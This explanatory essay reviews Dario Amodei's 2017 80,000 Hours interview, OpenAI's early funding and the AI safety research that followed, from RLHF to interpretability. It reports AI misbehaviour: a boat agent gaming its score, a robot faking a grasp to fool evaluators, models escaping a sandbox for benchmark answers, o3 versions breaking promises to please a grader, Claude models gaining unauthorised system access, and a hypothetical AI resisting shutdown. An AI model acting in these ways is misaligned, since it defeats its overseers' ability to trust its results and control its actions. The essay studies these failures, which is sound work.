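# Dario Amodei's 2017 interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast on OpenAI and AI safety

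## What was the interview, and what was OpenAI when it was recorded?

Robert Wiblin interviewed Dario Amodei for the third episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). Amodei, a physicist by training, was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, a young nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, especially harm their designers didn't intend. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021 and which competes directly with OpenAI. The interview is worth reading today mainly because it records in detail what he thought about dangerous AI, OpenAI and rivalry between laboratories before he had his own company to defend.

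### The episode

80,000 Hours gives free career advice, online and in person, to people who want their work to do good. It is named for the rough number of hours in a career. It was founded in 2011 and is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Wiblin was 80,000 Hours' director of research. The podcast was new enough that he apologised for the sound and told listeners the staff were still working out how best to use the format.

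The conversation runs a little over an hour and a half. According to 80,000 Hours' time-stamped outline, the first 55 minutes cover OpenAI, the case for worrying about AI, and Amodei's own research. Most of the rest is practical advice on getting a job like his, though the last ten minutes or so return to policy and the danger of an arms race. The transcript contains errors, such as "arms rice" for "arms race", so the exact wording of some answers is uncertain.

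The episode came out on 21 July 2017. Nobody on it gives the recording date, but two remarks suggest the first week of July. Amodei says a paper on learning from human preferences, which he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, came out "about three weeks ago", and it appeared on 12 June. Wiblin mentions that everyone is alarmed about North Korea's intercontinental missiles, which North Korea first tested on 4 July. The date matters a little because OpenAI's leaders were about to reconsider what kind of organisation they ran.

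### From biophysics to OpenAI

Amodei earned his doctorate in biophysics at Princeton. He used models from statistical physics to describe networks of neurons, then used physics and electronics to take the measurements needed to test those models. After a short time as a postdoctoral researcher, he joined the Chinese internet company Baidu in late 2014, where he helped lead work on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. In 2015 he moved to Google Brain, Google's original AI research group. In 2016 he was joint lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that set out a research agenda for the field, and around July of that year he joined OpenAI.

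He gave Wiblin two reasons for leaving biology, curiosity and impact. He had wanted to understand intelligence through the brain, but by the end of his doctorate AI had begun to work in a way it had not when he started, and building parts of an intelligence looked like a better route than studying "the messiness of the brain". He also argued that sanitation, flight and medicine all came from human intelligence, which is more or less fixed. A machine that matched or exceeded it, he thought, would speed up all such advances and might in time end disease or even war. Work on AI therefore felt closer to the root of the problem than biology, where he might help to cure one disease. He reasoned that if AI could go badly wrong, one person's work on reducing that risk could also make a large difference.

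### The technical vocabulary

Much of the conversation assumes some knowledge of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programmers write a procedure that finds the rules for a task, from examples or by trial and error, instead of writing the rules themselves. The older approach, the "expert system", used hand-written logical rules. Amodei thought machine learning had won. Input from a camera or microphone is fuzzy and statistical, so fixed rules for recognising a face will always be brittle.

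Most modern machine learning uses neural networks, which are long calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as turning every negative number into zero. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error ("back-propagation") and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Amodei remarked that this is nearly all there is to know about how people build a network that handles images. Understanding what happens inside a network after training is much harder.

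In supervised learning, the training data includes the desired outputs. Amodei's example was a set of images, each labeled as a dog, a cat or a computer. After training on enough labeled images, the network can label new ones. He described this as static, a one-off prediction of one thing from another.

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system acts in an environment and learns to increase a numerical reward. Amodei's example was the board game Go, where the system and its opponent take turns and the winner is known only at the end. The rule that assigns the reward is called the reward function, and it is easy to write for Go. The system gets 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and nothing before the end. If r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T are the rewards at each step, the system tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. In Go every term but the last is zero, so part of the difficulty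 is working out which of a hundred earlier moves led to the result. Amodei favoured reinforcement learning because human aims have a similar structure. Getting an education or raising a family takes years of acting and responding, and the reward comes late. But nobody can write the reward function for a good conversation as they can for Go, and much of his safety research grew out of this problem.

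Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Amodei preferred the term to "superintelligence", which presupposes a machine far beyond human level. He did not doubt that machines would eventually reach human level, but he thought nobody knew whether they would go far beyond it.

### A nonprofit of 55 people

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015. By Amodei's count, it had about 55 staff when he spoke. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, gave the same number in an email of 12 July 2017, which OpenAI (2024) released during its legal fight with Musk. Amodei said OpenAI's research agenda was close to that of DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. Both concentrated on reinforcement learning across many environments, had safety teams, and thought about AGI more than other groups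 did. OpenAI was smaller and, he said, more selective in hiring.

OpenAI was winding down one project, Universe, which connected learning systems to a web browser so that they could play thousands of online games from the pixels on the screen. Amodei had hoped to use it for safety research, for instance by training a system on one racing game and watching how it misbehaved in another. But Universe forced the many copies of the learning program to run out of step with one another, which worked poorly with machine learning methods, and OpenAI was moving to a replacement that worked better.

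The safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, a co-author of both papers already mentioned, and a third person was due to join in a few weeks. Later in the conversation, Amodei said "three or four" people were doing technical safety work. By either count, that was around one employee in twenty.

The episode is least reliable on OpenAI's funding. In his introduction, Wiblin wrote that OpenAI had a billion dollars at its disposal. That was the sum in the launch announcement, but Fortune (2015) reported at the time that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. OpenAI never had that much money. In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else in total. The post also quoted a 2015 email in which Musk urged a figure far above $100 million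 "to avoid sounding hopeless". Musk has put his own share at about $100 million, in a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), and at $38 million, in court testimony reported by Legum (2026) in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*. Amodei declined to give Wiblin a budget, but he named the main donors as Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through a foundation called Good Ventures.

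When Wiblin asked whether OpenAI might sell something to pay for more computing power, Amodei answered that it relied on donations "at this point" and that he was not sure a nonprofit could sell things. American nonprofits can, within limits. His answer matched OpenAI's formal position. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI said it did not plan to take part in developing commercial products or to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations, according to the Associated Press report *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, published by ABC News.

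That position was settled for only a few more days. Sutskever's email of 12 July called for going from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and for hardware spending to grow exponentially each year. The next day Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, reported after a meeting with Musk that Musk thought the nonprofit form had been right early on but might no longer be, and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July, the day the episode came out, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and then become a for-profit that also built hardware. OpenAI blacked out some of the names in this correspondence, so it is unclear whether Amodei knew. His description to Wiblin was accurate when he gave it, but by the time the episode came out, OpenAI's leaders already meant to replace the arrangement he described.

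### What "open" meant

Wiblin asked about OpenAI's name. Amodei stressed that he had not been there when the founders chose it, but he understood "open" to mean that if someone solved the safety problems and built an AGI, the benefits should go to everyone and not only to its owners. He rejected the ideas that OpenAI existed to release open-source software, which anyone may use and change, and that it meant to build an AGI without precautions and give everybody a copy.

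The founders' private correspondence supports him. Fortune (2024) quoted a 2016 email in which Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, that "open" meant everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". But in 2023 Musk tweeted that he had named the company "Open" because it was open source.

Amodei called the open-source reading a "misunderstanding", which is unfair to the people who held it, because they got it from OpenAI. In its 2016 tax application, OpenAI promised to share software under open-source licences and described regular publication as central to its mission. The two positions can be reconciled, since Sutskever was writing about a later stage, and by 2017 OpenAI was reconciling them in public. On its mission page from about that time, it undertook to publish research and release tools,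 but added that in the long run it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons. Amodei was describing where the policy was heading, while the public had formed its view from OpenAI's earlier statements.

### Who paid for both sides of the conversation

Moskovitz's money reached OpenAI through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, that he and Cari Tuna fund. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. That is more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that the nonprofit seems to have raised in total. The grant also gave Open Philanthropy influence through its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who joined the board and, with one other member, was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

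On its grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were both its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two laboratories that best met its criteria, and credited that judgement in large part to its technical advisers. Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI's entire safety team, so they were advising a funder that chose their employer partly because of what its advisers said. Nothing on the page suggests that either man decided the grant.

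80,000 Hours belonged to it too. In a separate grant write-up, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $1,125,000 for 80,000 Hours, slightly more than the careers organisation had raised from all donors in the preceding year. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support* also dates that award to March 2017. The relationship lasted, and 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* page lists Coefficient Giving as the only donor in the top bracket, with more than £20 million since 2017. The page also lists $50,000 from Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that Altman then ran, for a place in its nonprofit programme.

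When Amodei named Moskovitz among OpenAI's donors, Wiblin went straight to a question about DeepMind without mentioning that Moskovitz was also funding 80,000 Hours. There is no sign that a funder shaped the questions, and some were sceptical: Wiblin asked whether people were exaggerating the risks, and whether only "a bunch of nerds" would expect intelligence to solve everything. But he was not neutral. His organisation measured its success by how many people changed their career plans, and its own funder found some of its claims about this "salesy". He ended the episode by inviting well-placed listeners to apply for coaching towards jobs at places like OpenAI, just after Amodei had told them OpenAI was hiring. The interview is good evidence of what Amodei believed and was happy to tell a friendly audience. Wiblin hardly pressed him on OpenAI's finances and plans, so the emails and grant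 pages are a better guide to those.

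## What safety problems did he describe, and what became of them?

Most of what Amodei told Wiblin about how AI systems go wrong came from a research agenda he had helped to write a year earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems* covers accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. It describes five problems that researchers could already test on existing systems, and sorts them by where the design goes wrong. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

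### Five problems and a cleaning robot

A designer can start with the wrong objective. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. This is a negative side effect, meaning damage to parts of the environment that the reward function does not cover. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in an office that could be damaged, from walls to sockets. Penalising every change to the room fails too, because the robot would then try to stop people from changing things. A better penalty might compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

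Reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent, also begins with a wrong objective. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can disable its own vision or cover the mess up.

Scalable oversight is the problem of guiding a system correctly when its designer knows what a good result looks like but people can check only a small part of what the system does. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. It could ask the office staff whether something is theirs, but it can't ask about every object on the floor.

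Learning can still go wrong when the objective is right. Safe exploration means trying new actions during learning without causing serious or irreversible harm. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the situations it later encounters, as when a robot uses behavior it learned in an office on a factory floor.

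On the podcast Amodei reduced these three stages to two, a wrong objective and a fault in learning. He put oversight under wrong objectives, reasoning that a system with little feedback fills the gaps in its own way. He did not name safe exploration, though Wiblin had asked for only "one or two" of the problems. He also brought up interpretability and adversarial examples, which were not on the list. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a neural network and why it gives its outputs. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a network fail, and they turned out to be hard to defend against. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that an attacker doesn't need a copy of the target network. The attacker can train a separate network on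 the same data, find images that fool it, and use those against the target.

### A boat, an accent and a photograph

Amodei's example of reward hacking came from Universe, the game platform OpenAI was winding down. He and Jack Clark had written it up in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the aim of the game CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

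The agent had learned to circle because circling earned more points than finishing the race could, so a better learning algorithm would only have made it circle more efficiently. Amodei concluded that a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, and that people cannot tell which behaviour to expect by reading the reward function. In the post, he and Clark guessed that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the problem.

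One of his examples of distributional shift was a speech recognition system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech. He said such a system handles American speakers perfectly but does terribly with British or Indian ones. More varied recordings help, but his concern was that the system fails silently.

The other example came from his time at Google, when the company's photo-labelling system tagged a Black person's picture of themselves as a gorilla. Google apologised. Amodei blamed both the algorithm and the training photographs, which included many animals and mostly white people, though at one point he oversimplified and said the network had been trained only on white people. Google's staff had given some thought to such failures beforehand, but the network did not flag this photograph as unlike the ones it was trained on.

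### Replacing the reward function with human choices

Amodei's new paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), addressed both reward hacking and scalable oversight. Its approach was based on the fact that people can often recognise a good result without being able to produce or define it. For example, few people can do a backflip, and fewer could write a formula for one, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks better.

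The agent begins by acting at random. A program shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better one, declares a tie or says that they can't compare them. These choices train a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which behaviour people prefer and replaces a hand-written reward function. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward. As the agent improves, the person sees new clips and makes finer distinctions, which improves the reward model.

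The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. Let R_A be the sum of those numbers for clip A, and R_B the sum for clip B. The predicted chance that the person will prefer A is

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the sums are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

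Training then penalises bad predictions with a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −log(0.27), or about 1.31, and the correction to the model's scores is nearly three times as strong. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, about 0.81. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the prediction in this example from 0.73 to about 0.71.

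With 700 choices, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although the agents never saw the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the real score, because an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes a car, and people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking one. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

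Amodei's figures for the amount of feedback were roughly right, though slightly too favourable to the method. He told Wiblin that an Atari game took about 10 million timesteps and a few thousand human choices, so a person had to watch less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour, or even a tenth of a percent. Christiano and colleagues reported 50 million timesteps and 5,500 choices. Each choice involved two clips of 25 timesteps, so people watched at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55 percent. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) also gave a figure of 0.1 percent, which is hard to get from the paper's numbers. The labelling took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

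Amodei remembered the backflip taking a few hundred choices and about 30 minutes of clicking, but the paper reports 900 choices in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which Amodei co-wrote, reports that the simulated robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time during that period, and that a reward function the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, while hired contractors did most of the labelling on the standard tasks, so the evidence that non-experts can teach a system comes from those tasks.

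### Where the method broke

In his own interview, Leike described what happened when people stopped giving feedback while the agent kept learning. The agent began to behave in ways that nobody had judged, and the reward model kept scoring this behaviour with full confidence. Christiano and colleagues reported that in Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same rally going endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true goal. A remedy for reward hacking had failed because of distributional shift, and like the photo-labelling system, it had failed without warning. The solution was to keep asking people for choices throughout training.

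That does not help if the people are fooled. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to help evaluators judge depth. Amodei mentioned the danger to Wiblin only in passing ("you don't want AI systems tricking you"), although he already had an example of it. Deception seems to me the more worrying of the two failures, since nobody can devise a fix for every way of fooling an evaluator.

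### From backflips to chatbots

Before 2017, most machine learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, according to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a retrospective by someone who worked on the method at OpenAI. The method later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2020 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, including Amodei and Christiano, applied it to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People compared two summaries of the same post, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizing model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

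The researchers now collected the choices in batches and left the reward model unchanged during each training run, much like the arrangement that had failed in Pong. But OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that they also penalised the language model for drifting from its starting version. That probably helped, because it kept the model near the kind of text people had judged.

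*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) extended the approach to a general assistant. Amodei had described the 2017 paper to Wiblin as "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem, but its method became a standard part of making a chatbot, and the developers of GPT-4 and Claude both relied on it.

Reward hacking also occurs when models are trained on human preferences. Researchers at Anthropic put the boat race in the same category as sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. If people prefer flattering answers, a reward model trained on their choices will score flattery highly.

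### Reward hacking in 2026

Some recent cases are much more serious than a boat going in circles. *Your AIs don't do what you want* describes an internal test at OpenAI in which models broke out of an isolated environment to get a benchmark's solutions instead of solving its problems.

Unlike the boat agent, language models can also reason about whoever is scoring them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a "grader" rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The paper calls this reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, which also makes reward-seeking hard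 to detect.

To detect it, they trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. A model that tries to do what its developers want should act as the leadership prefers in both cases. They used documents rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

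Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives results for versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in training. An earlier version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

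These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The documents also seem to have made the models more honest generally, probably by drawing attention to promises, so the gaps are more informative than the individual percentages. But it is hard to dismiss how much the gap grew, particularly because the late model often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. As training went on, the models also increasingly favored the grader on neutral questions of coding style, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

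This is a problem for the hope behind the 2017 method. The usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on cases where that goal leads to bad behaviour. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will also pass those cases. Better human feedback can make the reward match what people want, but it cannot by itself establish whether the model has learned to pursue the same thing or only to get the grader's approval.

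### Looking inside the network

In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that one possible answer was to explain a network's decisions, so that researchers could check that it was not doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. His co-author Chris Olah had already worked on images showing what makes a given artificial neuron respond most strongly. Amodei called the research urgent, but he did not know how it would become useful. Even if people could understand every unit in a network, there would be too many to go through, and someone would still have to turn the findings into something "actionable", such as correcting bad behaviour.

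His doubt was reasonable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team at Anthropic had moved away from its long-running attempt to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning will miss more. Another is that the company needs to find out why its models misbehave. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind.

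The most promising tools at Anthropic turn a network's internal activity into text, which is close to the translation Amodei was asking for. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

### What the list left out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object that the 2016 list puts too much weight on the designer's control over a system and too little on the organisations and people around it. They compare three of the five problems with real failures.

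Their best case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to identify the pedestrian, but the operator was also looking at a phone, and Uber's managers could check on operators but rarely did. American accident investigators gave the cause as an "inadequate safety culture". A better exploration algorithm would not have fixed that, even though the crash resembles a failure of safe exploration, since Uber was using public roads to gather data for a system that it expected to make mistakes.

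Raji and Dobbe also point out that side effects are not always accidents. A company may know that its product harms other people and sell it anyway because it is profitable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set such cases aside by defining an accident as something the designer did not intend. Raji and Dobbe less convincingly present their third case, IBM's Watson system for cancer care, as a failure of oversight. Watson's main problem was that it learned from guidelines and journal articles instead of patient records, which looks more like distributional shift.

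Both ways of looking at accidents were needed to explain what happened in the summer of 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In three of the incidents, a mistake in setting up an outside test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, the kind of cause Raji and Dobbe had in mind, and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", which closely resembles the problem of the robot and the vase.

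## Why did he want machine learning researchers to work on safety, and how did he tell them to start?

Amodei thought AI could destroy humanity but probably wouldn't. He told Wiblin he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AGI could not do so if its safety were handled badly enough. But he disagreed with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that had worried about this long before OpenAI existed. Some of them thought extinction was the default outcome, or that avoiding it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem. Amodei considered extinction a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to plan for.

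He also worried about less extreme failures. Self-driving cars had been 99.9 percent safe for almost a decade, he said, but they needed to be 99.999 percent safe, a failure rate 100 times lower. An AGI would act in a much wider range of situations than a car. If it ran the stock market before it knew how to, it could quickly do damage that would take a long time to undo. Even an AGI that did exactly what its owner wanted would be dangerous if that owner were a disturbed individual, or an organisation or state whose aims conflicted with humanity's.

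Amodei said "maybe it's more than 50%" about the chance that it would become clear how to make AGI safe as AGI got closer, which was the closest he came to giving a number. He suggested that the jobs people need an AGI for, such as scanning brains, might turn out to be easy to separate from questions of human values, or that safety might just be an area of machine learning where few people had tried yet. Wiblin did not ask him for the chance of catastrophe, and it can't be inferred from this estimate, because people might avoid disaster without finding a clear solution.

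When Wiblin asked whether people were overblowing the risk, Amodei compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which isn't a mistake just because the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. The comparison holds only if the alarm has few drawbacks and goes off when there is a fire. On the first point, Amodei said that he was not trying to slow AI down and that his work might even speed it up a little. MIRI disputes that the alarm would go off in a fire.

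### The case for experiments

Amodei had followed the AI safety community for a while and was unhappy with how abstractly it discussed an AGI's utility function and incentives. He suspected that these discussions relied on assumptions nobody had examined. Most machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines malevolently rising up against their creators, or feared that talking about it would encourage that idea. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was an attempt to give these researchers something they could work on.

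Amodei started from the premise that people easily fool themselves. In a long chain of reasoning about future machines, a mistake at any step can ruin the conclusion, and no experiment exposes it. As an illustration, an argument with ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely to be right, has only about a 35 percent chance of being right throughout. Amodei spoke of the "magic of empiricism" and was suspicious of any safety work that had no experimental results to correct it.

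Nobody could experiment on an AGI, so he looked for problems that have both a weak and a strong form. Google's photo-labelling error was a weak form of distributional shift. A stronger form would be an AGI that learned in a simulation and then broke things in the real world, where much was different. Researchers could work on the weak form now and update their methods as systems improved. He said reinforcement learning already worked this way, since the same general framework covers a program that walks across a grid and one that plays Go. He thought powerful systems almost certainly posed other dangers specific to them, but he was much less confident that anyone could identify those dangers in advance.

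Many of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI thought safety mattered in the long run but were not sure anyone could work on it yet. Some saw the new paper on human preferences as ordinary machine learning with no connection to AGI. Amodei conceded that they might be right, because the final systems might be too different for the work to matter. In that case he would still have done some decent machine learning, and safety would have had to wait anyway. If they were wrong, the field would have a head start on safety.

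Jeff Kaufman, who spent much of that July trying to decide how seriously to take the risk, raised a different objection. He asked why anyone would need to work on safety for altruistic reasons when companies also want their systems to do what they are told. In Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei answered that industry will tend to underinvest in safety and transparency research because it is difficult and its benefits are more long-term than short-term. He added that there were many more promising directions than people to pursue them, so what researchers explored depended heavily on what interested them.

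He also told Kaufman why he thought the work was urgent. An intelligent system has to predict its environment, act on its predictions, and have complex goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, using tasks whose goals are easy to state, such as winning at Go. If AGI arrived while they were still new to specifying complex goals, they might lack the practice to get it right. The risk would be much higher if AGI came soon, perhaps because it needed only "extensions of what we have today and a lot of scaling".

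The colleagues who saw no connection with later systems were wrong about the human-preferences work, since its method became a standard part of training chatbots. But its success also shows a weakness in Amodei's argument. He wanted safety research that would be valuable as machine learning even to people who didn't care about long-term safety. The more valuable it is to them, the more it helps companies build and sell powerful AI, and the less likely they are to neglect it. He told Wiblin that any acceleration was "probably a minor effect", but didn't explain why. His prediction of underinvestment is more plausible for work with no immediate product, such as understanding what goes on inside a network.

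Kaufman remained undecided. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), he guessed that most machine learning researchers thought the *Concrete Problems* approach was good machine learning but no extra help against superintelligence. The researchers he spoke to were generally harsher about MIRI. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told him that the AI risk community was making self-consistent deductions that nobody tested, and that if no one could tell whether this was progress, it probably wasn't. By September, in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), Kaufman leaned towards the view that safety research would be easier to do later. He thought the best reason to do some already was to build a field of researchers and to stop the rest of the profession from deciding that safety was not its business. His case for waiting relied on AGI being "pretty far" away.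 It looks weaker now, because chatbots trained on human preferences reached the public only five years later.

### Do the lessons carry over?

Amodei had already argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in October 2013, a year before he took his first job in AI. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of the meeting, which also included Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, later one of Amodei's co-authors on *Concrete Problems*. Amodei asked whether a larger AI would be unsafe if it included a statistical vision system of the kind Google might produce within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about that. He worried more about the parts of a system that choose its actions, and most about any part that could rewrite the system, because one error there might permanently change its purpose.

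Steinhardt wanted to know why Yudkowsky distrusted statistical testing. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted it to provide what it guarantees. Suppose someone draws 1,000 items at random from a barrel and none is defective. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, a standard rule gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next item is defective. But the rule applies only if the next item comes from the same barrel. Testing an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world is different, he said, because the real-world trial is not drawn from the same distribution. He called this a "context change".

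That is distributional shift, which is on Amodei's own list, so the two men agreed about the problem. They disagreed about whether researchers can learn anything useful about the extreme case from mild ones.

MIRI's researchers have since developed their side of the argument. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares imagined a team called OpenMind that trains its AI to follow instructions in games, accept being switched off and answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment, meaning getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, was easy after all. Then the AI becomes able to master fields far outside its training, but its good behaviour doesn't carry over, and it starts resisting shutdown and deceiving its operators.

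Soares expects this because "capabilities generalize further than alignment". A system can learn the same lessons about accurate reasoning from many different tasks, so almost any kind of training makes it more competent, but nothing comparable pushes its goals towards what people want. His main analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants by giving them a taste for food and sex. When humans became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

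MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) applies this to experiments on existing systems. It says that many of the relevant problems "don't naturally appear at lower, passively safe levels of capability", so developers have to solve them "on the first critical try". As a comparison, it says that watching someone play a board game, when they know you are watching, won't tell you whether they would abuse great power if they received it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

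In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), Yudkowsky used an imaginary Ponzi scheme to attack the appeal to evidence itself. The scheme's spokesman says that everyone who invested has got back 144 percent of their money after two years, and calls any doubt about the next investors unscientific theorising. But a Ponzi scheme also pays its early investors, because that attracts more of them. The Epistemologist, the character who argues against the spokesman, replies that "there's more than one reason they could be behaving nicely around low stakes". If an honest manager and a fraudster would both certainly have repaid the early investors, the repayments don't change the odds that the manager is honest. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks the good behaviour of an AI too weak to deceive anyone is very little evidence of how one strong enough to succeed would behave.

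Yudkowsky's point about good behaviour is a good answer to anyone who cites a well-behaved chatbot as proof that superintelligence will be safe. A later reviewer of the essay reported finding nobody who had made that argument in 2024, and Amodei didn't make it in 2017. He wanted researchers to look for ways weak systems fail. Yudkowsky's point doesn't change the value of examples like the boat that went in circles, which was informative because it misbehaved.

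Soares's objection is harder to answer, because he expects successful research on weak systems to produce "a false sense of security". If he is right, the work has a drawback that Amodei left out when he said that little would be lost. But Soares's position is hard to test. He acknowledged the "inconvenient property" that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, since he expects little further evidence in advance. The evolutionary analogy can also be disputed. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to MIRI's case, points out that most people still want children, and often specifically their own. Its other argument, that current models already follow instructions in a very wide range of situations, is weaker, because those models could not take over if they tried. A review in Lawfare of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book called its central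 thesis unproven and listed the difficulty of alignment among the questions it left open.

In experiments on OpenAI's o3, later versions of the model acted increasingly on what they believed the grader wanted. Behaving well for an evaluator is close to what MIRI fears from a superintelligence. Researchers measured a version of it in a much weaker system, which is how Amodei hoped safety research would work, but measuring the problem has not solved it. Amodei gave a good reason to do the research, but little reason to share his optimism about the outcome.

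### How to get in

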